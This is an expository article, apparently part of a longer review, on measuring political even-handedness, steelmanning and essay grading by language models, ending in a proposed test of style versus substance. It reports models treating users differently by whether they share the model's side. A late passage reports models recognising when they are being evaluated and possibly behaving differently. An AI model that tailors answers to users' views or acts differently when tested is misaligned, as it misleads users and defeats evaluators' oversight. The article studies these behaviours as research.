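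All six models argued either side on request, yet they treated users differently depending on whether the users shared the model's side. For these models, then, stating opposing views well isn't the sign of objectivity that Caplan thought it was. This makes wording matter when someone asks about an essay. "Help me think through this argument" invites the model to mix its opinion with the user's. "Give the strongest case for this claim" asks the model to improve the argument, so it would be the wrong way to get a faithful report of the essay. No one has tested these requests on whole essays.

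### Reading the model's side from its activations

A model that argues smoothly for the other side might have no view on the question. To check, Pradhan and colleagues examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. They could do this only for Ministral, Muse and Qwen, the three models whose weights are public.

The researchers used a linear probe to predict whether the position in the request matched the model's own side. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations and gives a yes-or-no answer. The researchers already knew the model's side from the forced choices, so they could train the probe on some questions and test it on others.

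The result is most striking for Ministral, which followed users almost perfectly on public policy, so its replies gave little evidence of its own side. The probe still identified that side for 88% of requests, compared with 53% for a baseline that learned nothing from the activations.

The probe may have picked up something other than agreement. For example, if Ministral tends to choose the more conventional answer, a probe that detected conventional answers would also score well. Probes trained on four subject areas still worked on the fifth, so a quirk of the policy questions is an unlikely explanation. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may partly reflect the general character the model adopts as an assistant.

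They also tested whether this signal affects what a model writes. They calculated the direction in which the activations differ between agreement and disagreement, then pushed the activations the opposite way while the model was responding. In the hypothetical version, Qwen's average score went from +1.29, in favour of its own side, to −1.76, against it. An equally strong push in a random direction didn't have this effect. Muse barely moved when the researchers pushed only in conversations where it disagreed with the user. At full strength, the push garbled about half of Ministral's replies, but a weaker push moved them the same way and left nearly all of them readable.

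In advocacy, the same push left all three models arguing for the requested side. The trace of their own side barely changed for Ministral and Muse, and rose from 0.03 to 0.50 for Qwen, which is still small on a four-point scale. So these models seem to carry a signal of whether they agree with a position even when they argue for it, but the signal has little influence on which side they defend. The judges didn't score how good a case the models made, so the signal's effect on that is unknown.

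### The developers' own tests

Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political bias in late 2025. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that sends a model two requests on one topic from opposing political sides, such as asking it to write persuasive essays for and against the same policy. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses five questions per topic, with wording that ranges from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative.

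| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics | About 500 questions on 100 topics |
| What counts as bias | Unequal depth, engagement or evidence; measured separately, ignoring opposing views and refusing | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, one-sided coverage, refusing |
| Grader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 thinking |
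| Scale | Share of pairs treated even-handedly | 0 to 1, where lower is less biased |
| Results | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% | o3 0.138, GPT-4o 0.107, the GPT-5 models about 30% lower than earlier ones |

Anthropic's test is closer to steelmanning because many of its prompts ask for a one-sided argument or essay. OpenAI's test is more about conversation. It counts one-sided coverage as bias only when the user hasn't asked for one side, so it would not penalize a requested steelman for being one-sided. In OpenAI's test, strongly charged liberal questions pulled models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

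Anthropic's percentages count pairs and don't show how much the essays in each pair differed. According to *political-neutrality-eval*, the code Anthropic released with the test, the grader gives a probability that a pair is even-handed, and anything over 0.5 counts as a pass. Two equally thin essays could pass, since the grader assesses equal treatment regardless of quality.

The measure of opposing views is a poor test of steelmanning. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of its responses and Llama 4 in 31%. Doing so improves a balanced explanation, but someone who asked for the strongest case may not want caveats in it. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to mention opposing perspectives in political discussions, but this doesn't show whether it became better at stating one side.

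Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported even-handedness scores of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, found no statement of how many prompt pairs the new run used or which model graded it.

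The site also ran its own test of 36 pairs with a judge from outside Anthropic, which rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. Those scores are consistent with a rate of 99%, but also with much lower rates. A model that was even-handed on 94% of pairs, as Sonnet 4.5 was in 2025, would score at least 34 nearly two thirds of the time. OpenAI had added no newer results to its post by October 2026.

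### When models grade models

Both companies used their own models to grade their own models. The Ars Technica article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* objects that GPT-5 was assessing GPT-5, and that its training data no doubt contained opinions too. If a grader shares a slant with the model it grades, it will rate slanted answers as neutral.

Anthropic's grader placed Gemini and Grok slightly above both Claude models, which doesn't suggest crude favouritism. When Anthropic tried other graders on a smaller sample, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same even-handedness verdict as GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and the same as Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders agreed with one another only 85% of the time in a similar exercise, and Anthropic concludes that models are more consistent than people.

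The 92% agreement is less impressive after allowing for chance. The six models in the main test averaged about 90% on even-handedness. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree on 82% of them, so 92% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.56.

The graders also applied different standards of fairness. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response only described the issue as complex instead of doing what the user asked. It also passed some pairs in which one side got noticeably better evidence and a clearer argument. Claude graded these pairs as failures. Claude's standard suits steelmanning better, because a vague statement of a view is not its strongest version.

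OpenAI checked its grader against reference answers it had prepared, and reports no results from another company's grader. Even those answers didn't get a perfect score of zero, so small differences between models that score near zero may mean little.

One of Anthropic's published aims is for Claude to pass the ideological Turing test by describing each side's views "in ways that side would recognize and support". Yet both companies, like Pradhan and colleagues, used model graders, which have no political community to represent, instead of asking people on either side. A simple alternative, suggested by the 1972 experiment, would be to mix a model's statements of a view with statements by people who hold it, and ask other holders which ones they accept. Researchers would also need to ask what was missing, because an adherent could agree with every sentence of a bland summary that left out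 the reason they cared about most.

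## A test that separates substance from style

None of the experiments so far tests the whole task of identifying and judging the argument of a long rhetorical essay. But a teacher, an editor or a small research group could combine these experiments' methods to test a particular model. Nobody appears to have run all of the test proposed below. The tester collects essays whose authors have written down what they are arguing, makes altered versions of each essay, and compares the model's answers across the versions.

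### Essays with an answer key from the author

The test needs about 40 unpublished essays of the length and kind the tester cares about. Before drafting, each writer notes the main claim and the two or three reasons essential to the case for it. After finishing, the writer corrects this note to match what the essay ended up arguing. The tester shows the essay to a model only after the note has been corrected.

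*Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the precedent for relying on authors. Nine writers supplied 25 of their own unpublished short stories and judged summaries of them by GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B, all models from 2023. GPT-4 got full marks for faithfulness on 44% of the stories and for interpretation, which meant touching on themes the writer had hoped to communicate, on 56%. Two of the findings still matter for the design, though those scores are out of date. All three models did worse on stories with unreliable narrators, which is a reason to include an ironic version of each essay. Models were also poor substitutes for the writers as judges. GPT-4's ratings of the summaries correlated with the writers' at 0.46 on coverage and 0.21 on interpretation, and Claude's had no significant correlation with them.

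Subbiah and colleagues also checked that the stories were new to the models, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts each next word. A memorised text has a perplexity close to 1. A small Llama 2 model had a perplexity of 1.3 on the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* and between 9.2 and 21.6 on the stories. A tester can repeat this check with any open model.

The writers in that study judged each summary after reading it, so a plausible interpretation could have influenced what they thought they had meant. Creanga and Dinu (2026) avoided this in *Reading Between the Lines* by having 55 people write down a question before writing a short text that answered it. Each person then added two decoy questions that a reader might mistake for the real one. Everyone worked by hand in a classroom so that no chatbot could help. One text answers "Why do people get upset?", and one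 of its decoys is about how small misunderstandings escalate into big conflicts.

Creanga and Dinu report that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.75 on the 335 texts and human raters 0.66, and conclude that models now do better than people. The comparison may not be fair. The human raters chose from three questions, while at least two of the models' scores match the paper's figures for how closely the models' own wording resembled the real question. The texts were only about 80 words long. The decoy questions are still worth copying. Each author could add two claims that a careless reader might attribute to the essay, which would make it easier to tell when a model's answer is wrong.

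An essay can also have more than one fair reading. In *KRISTEVA*, Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) allowed for this when they used students' exam essays to build 1,331 multiple-choice questions about literary passages. The credited answer had to be clearly more reasonable than the alternatives, though other interpretations could also be correct. The course instructor checked that three worse alternatives were possible for each credited answer.

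The models, most of them from 2024, answered 49.7% to 69.7% of the questions correctly, and three doctoral students answered 61.5% to 74.7% of a smaller set. Sui and colleagues stress that people beat the best model on 10 of the 11 question types, but this comparison uses the highest of the three students' scores for each type. The students' average of 65.6% was below the best model's score. Agreement between students who answered the same questions was only 0.52 to 0.64 on a measure related to kappa. A language model also wrote most of the wrong options, which may have made them easier for other models to spot.

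The equivalent for essays is an answer key that lists several acceptable statements of the argument and several unacceptable ones. For the library passage, the acceptable statements could include "Mill Road should stay open on Sundays because that is its busiest day" and a version that adds that this is fair to people who can only come on Sundays. The unacceptable ones would include "libraries should open seven days a week", which the writer never says.

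### Six versions of each essay

The altered versions turn the essays into a set of paired tests. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) applies the same principle to short answers, using some edits that should change a judge's verdict and others that should not.

| Version | What changes | What stays the same | In the library passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | Everything | The passage as written |
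| Plain | Stories, jokes and repetition go | The claim and every reason, including reasons inside stories | "Some people can come only on Sundays" replaces the grandmother |
| Padded | Repetition and asides increase | The claim and the reasons | Three more sentences say that people come on Sundays |
| Premise removed | One key reason goes | The claim, the other reasons and the style | The door counter disappears |
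| Ironic | The narrator recommends what the author opposes | The author's own claim and reasons | The narrator congratulates the council on locking out its largest crowd |
| Opposite conclusion | The claim and its evidence reverse | Style, length and structure | The counter shows that Sundays are quietest, so Mill Road should close then |

The last two versions mainly test extraction. A model that reports what such essays usually say will give the original thesis for the reversed essay, and one that reads literally will give the narrator's thesis for the ironic essay. The author should write or approve the ironic version, since irony depends on what the author means, and the prompt shouldn't mention irony. The reversed version also shows whether the grader favours one side, much as Zahraei and colleagues' paired documents did for summaries.

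Removing a premise without leaving a noticeable gap takes care. *Mind the Gap* (Stahl, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that does this for learner essays. It looked for sentences that were central to the essay and contributed most to an automatic quality score, and deleted one only if the sentences on either side could plausibly follow each other. The shortened arguments read almost as naturally as the originals, with mean ratings of 2.22 and 2.28 on a three-point scale. But readers found the argument weaker in only 61% of 200 cases. In 29% they saw no difference, and in 10% they thought the shorter argument was better supported. An author's key should improve on this because it identifies the reason that matters. The tester then has to delete every mention of that reason, which an essayist may repeat several times.

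In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) damaged the reasoning in 133 full papers on AI, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause or weakening a result so that it no longer supported the conclusion. They also made harmless edits, such as changing American spelling to British, to measure how much a review changes when nothing important in the paper has changed. None of the 12 automatic reviewers they tested, all built on models from 2025 or earlier, changed its reviews significantly more for the damaged reasoning than for the harmless edits.

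The essay test also needs an edit that leaves the argument intact. Deleting a premise shortens the essay, and a judge biased toward length might lower the grade just because the essay is shorter. Deleting an equally long passage that plays no part in the argument would show how much of the drop is due to length.

Style can change a model's verdict on a whole document even when the reasoning stays the same. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of 504 conference papers twice, once in a more confident tone and once in a more cautious one. All six models that reviewed them scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one. The preference was most lopsided for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the confident version higher for 40% of the papers and the cautious version higher for 6%, with the rest tied.

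### Checking the versions

Before any model grades an altered version, two readers should compare it with the original without knowing which is which. They list the claim and reasons in each, say whether the reasons are equally good, and mark any apparent gaps in the text. The tester rewrites any version that has an unintended change or lacks an intended one.

For *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), two people examined 320 pairs of research ideas that were supposed to differ only in style, and 93.1% of the pairs had the same substance. At that rate, about three of 40 padded essays would need rewriting. Dycke and Gurevych's annotators judged that 90.2% of the edits meant to damage a paper's soundness did so, but that only 79.4% of them changed no more than necessary.

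A version written by a model has a less visible flaw. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that a model asked to change one quality of a text changes others as well. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrected typos, whatever the instruction. If a model pads a human essay, the grade may therefore rise because of the model's polish rather than the padding. To correct for this, the model pads the essay and then cuts the padding out again, and the tester compares the padded and shortened versions instead of comparing either with the original. Both have the polish, so it should cancel out, but only if the model polishes about as much when it cuts as when it pads.

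*Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) offers another way around the problem. A model writes every version from the same content, each in a different style, such as cautious or visionary. That would work for the plain and padded versions, but the test would then be about model prose. For 40 essays, having people write the padding is probably simplest.

### Four scores

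**Extraction** is the model's success at stating the argument, averaged over the essays:

extraction = claim match × F1 for the reasons

The claim match is 1 if the model's main claim is on the accepted list and 0 if it isn't. If the author listed three reasons, and the model gives the right claim with four reasons, two of them on the list, the score is 1 × 0.57 = 0.57. A model that reports the narrator's claim in the ironic version scores 0, however well it lists the narrator's reasons. When the tester removes a premise from the essay, they also remove it from the answer key. A model that lists the missing premise anyway loses precision, so the score penalises models for repairing an argument they should only report.

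**The style effect** is how much the grade rises when the essay gains words but no reasons:

style effect = average of (grade of padded version − grade of original)

**The substance effect** is how much the grade falls when the essay loses a key reason:

substance effect = average of (grade of original − grade of version with premise removed)

**Recognition** applies to the steelman. The tester asks the model separately for the strongest case for the essay's claim. Adherents then judge its statements mixed with statements from their own side, the variant of the ideological Turing test suggested in the previous section:

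recognition = share of model's statements accepted − share of adherents' own statements accepted

If adherents accept 30 of the model's 40 statements and 34 of the 40 from their own side, the score is 0.75 − 0.85 = −0.10. The adherents should also say what is missing.

The style and substance effects have to be read together, because a grader that gave every essay 7 out of 10 would have a style effect of zero and be useless. Ji and colleagues found something close to this in OpenReviewer, a small model trained to review papers. When it judged ideas alongside a fixed set of background literature, style hardly affected its scores, but it never scored the better-supported version of an idea above the weaker one.

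Unlike the style effect above, Ji and colleagues' measure of style bias ignores the direction of each change, so it counts random variation between two gradings as bias. Averaging signed differences lets random changes cancel out, but it can also hide the bias of a grader that raises scores for padding in some essays and lowers them in others. The tester should also report the spread of the differences.

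### A worked example

These figures are invented. A model grades 40 essays on a ten-point scale, with people having written the padding.

| Version | Mean grade | Effect | Likely range of the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.8 | | |
| Padded | 7.4 | Style: 0.6 | 0.22 to 0.98 |
| Premise removed | 6.5 | Substance: 0.3 | −0.08 to 0.68 |

For each essay, the tester subtracts one grade from the other. Suppose that the standard deviation of these differences, which measures how much they vary between essays, is 1.2 for both comparisons. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in their average, is:

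standard error = 1.2 / √40 = 0.19

An effect has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The padding effect is more than three times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The premise effect is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

This grader fails the test because it rewards words that add nothing, and there is no good evidence that it detects when a key reason is missing. If the two effects add up, a writer could delete the best reason, pad the essay and raise the grade from 6.8 to 7.1.

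This test provides no positive evidence that the grades depend on an essay's reasons, and anyone who wants to rely on the grades needs that evidence. It also doesn't prove that the grader ignores substance, because the true premise effect could be as large as 0.68. The ranges for the premise and padding effects overlap, so the test doesn't prove that padding affects the grades more than the premise does.

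A larger test could settle the matter. It would need about 125 essays to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.3. Grading each version several times would reduce that number. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had models review the same ten papers ten times each. The standard deviation of a single paper's scores was about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If the grader's standard deviation is 0.5, averaging five gradings of each version would cut the standard deviation of the differences from 1.2 to about 1.0, and 90 essays would be enough.

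The tester should also confirm that the test can detect the problems it is meant to find. Dycke and Gurevych added an artificial reviewer that knew about each flaw, mentioned it and lowered the score, and their test clearly detected the difference. Macharla Vasu and colleagues instead told models to put substantial weight on style. GPT-5.5 had shown little preference for writing typical of native speakers, but with this instruction it scored such papers higher 6.8 times as often as it scored them lower. For the essays, the tester could tell one extra grader which premise is missing and instruct another to reward fluent writing. If the test can't distinguish these two graders, its result for the real grader means little.

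### Objections to the test

Authors may misjudge their own essays. They know what they meant, which can stop them from noticing that they never said it. They can also be too easily impressed. One writer in Subbiah and colleagues' study praised a summary for analysis that "even I—the writer—hadn't done". Summaries that got full marks for interpretation still contained, on average, at least one interpretive error that the writers themselves had marked.

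The best reply is to have two other people read each essay and write down its argument without seeing the author's note. If both miss a reason that the author listed, the essay probably doesn't convey it, and a model shouldn't lose marks for missing it. The author remains the authority on what the essay was meant to argue, which matters most for the ironic version. The style and substance effects depend less on the author, because the readers who check the versions can confirm that the padding adds nothing to the argument and that the missing premise matters.

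Another objection is that cutting style may cut argument. The grandmother's story contains a premise, and even changing the tone can change a claim. In a sample from Macharla Vasu and colleagues' rewrites, papers with different styles "invariably" differ in content in the confident version, but only tend to in the cautious one. The scope of the claim changed even though the rewriter was instructed to keep the scope of every claim.

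The style effect is the difference in grade between the original and a padded version, which keeps every original sentence and so can't lose an argument. The plain version gives weaker evidence because, if its grade falls, the grader may have been rewarding charm, or the rewrite may have lost a reason that nobody had stated explicitly. Anyone who thinks a story can be an argument in its own right will favour the second explanation, and this test can't rule it out.

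Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the evaluation as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

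Recognizing the test wouldn't help the model much anyway. Each version goes into a new conversation with an ordinary request for a grade, so the model has nothing to compare it with. Since many real essays are padded, it can't tell whether an essay is the original or the padded version. A model that detects signs of a test might still read more carefully than usual, which would make a failure more convincing but a pass less reassuring.

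### Giving human readers the same test

A model's scores are hard to interpret without human scores for comparison. Readers would remember an essay they had already graded, so each reader should see only one version of each essay. With 40 essays, six versions of each and three grades per version, the test needs 720 gradings, or 18 readers who grade 40 essays each. Every reader should get a similar mix of versions, so that a harsh grader lowers all the averages about equally. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), which compared students' first and final drafts, controlled for harshness by having the same teacher grade both, in random order and without knowing which was which.

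People may not be good at separating substance from style. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports that meaningless padding didn't raise the scores from one LLM-based system, and that duplicated text generally lowered them. Spelling errors hardly affected the system's scores until more than 30% of the characters were wrong, whereas human raters in earlier studies scored texts with and without spelling errors very differently. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that people rate the same scientific abstract lower when its English seems non-native.

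The human results would change how a tester interprets the worked example. If human readers took a full point off for the missing premise and added no points for padding, the model would be clearly worse than people at the task. If they rewarded padding as much as the model did, the model may have learned a human habit, and replacing it with a human grader wouldn't help. If they didn't mark down the missing premise either, the tester should check whether the essay still implies it before counting this as the model's error.
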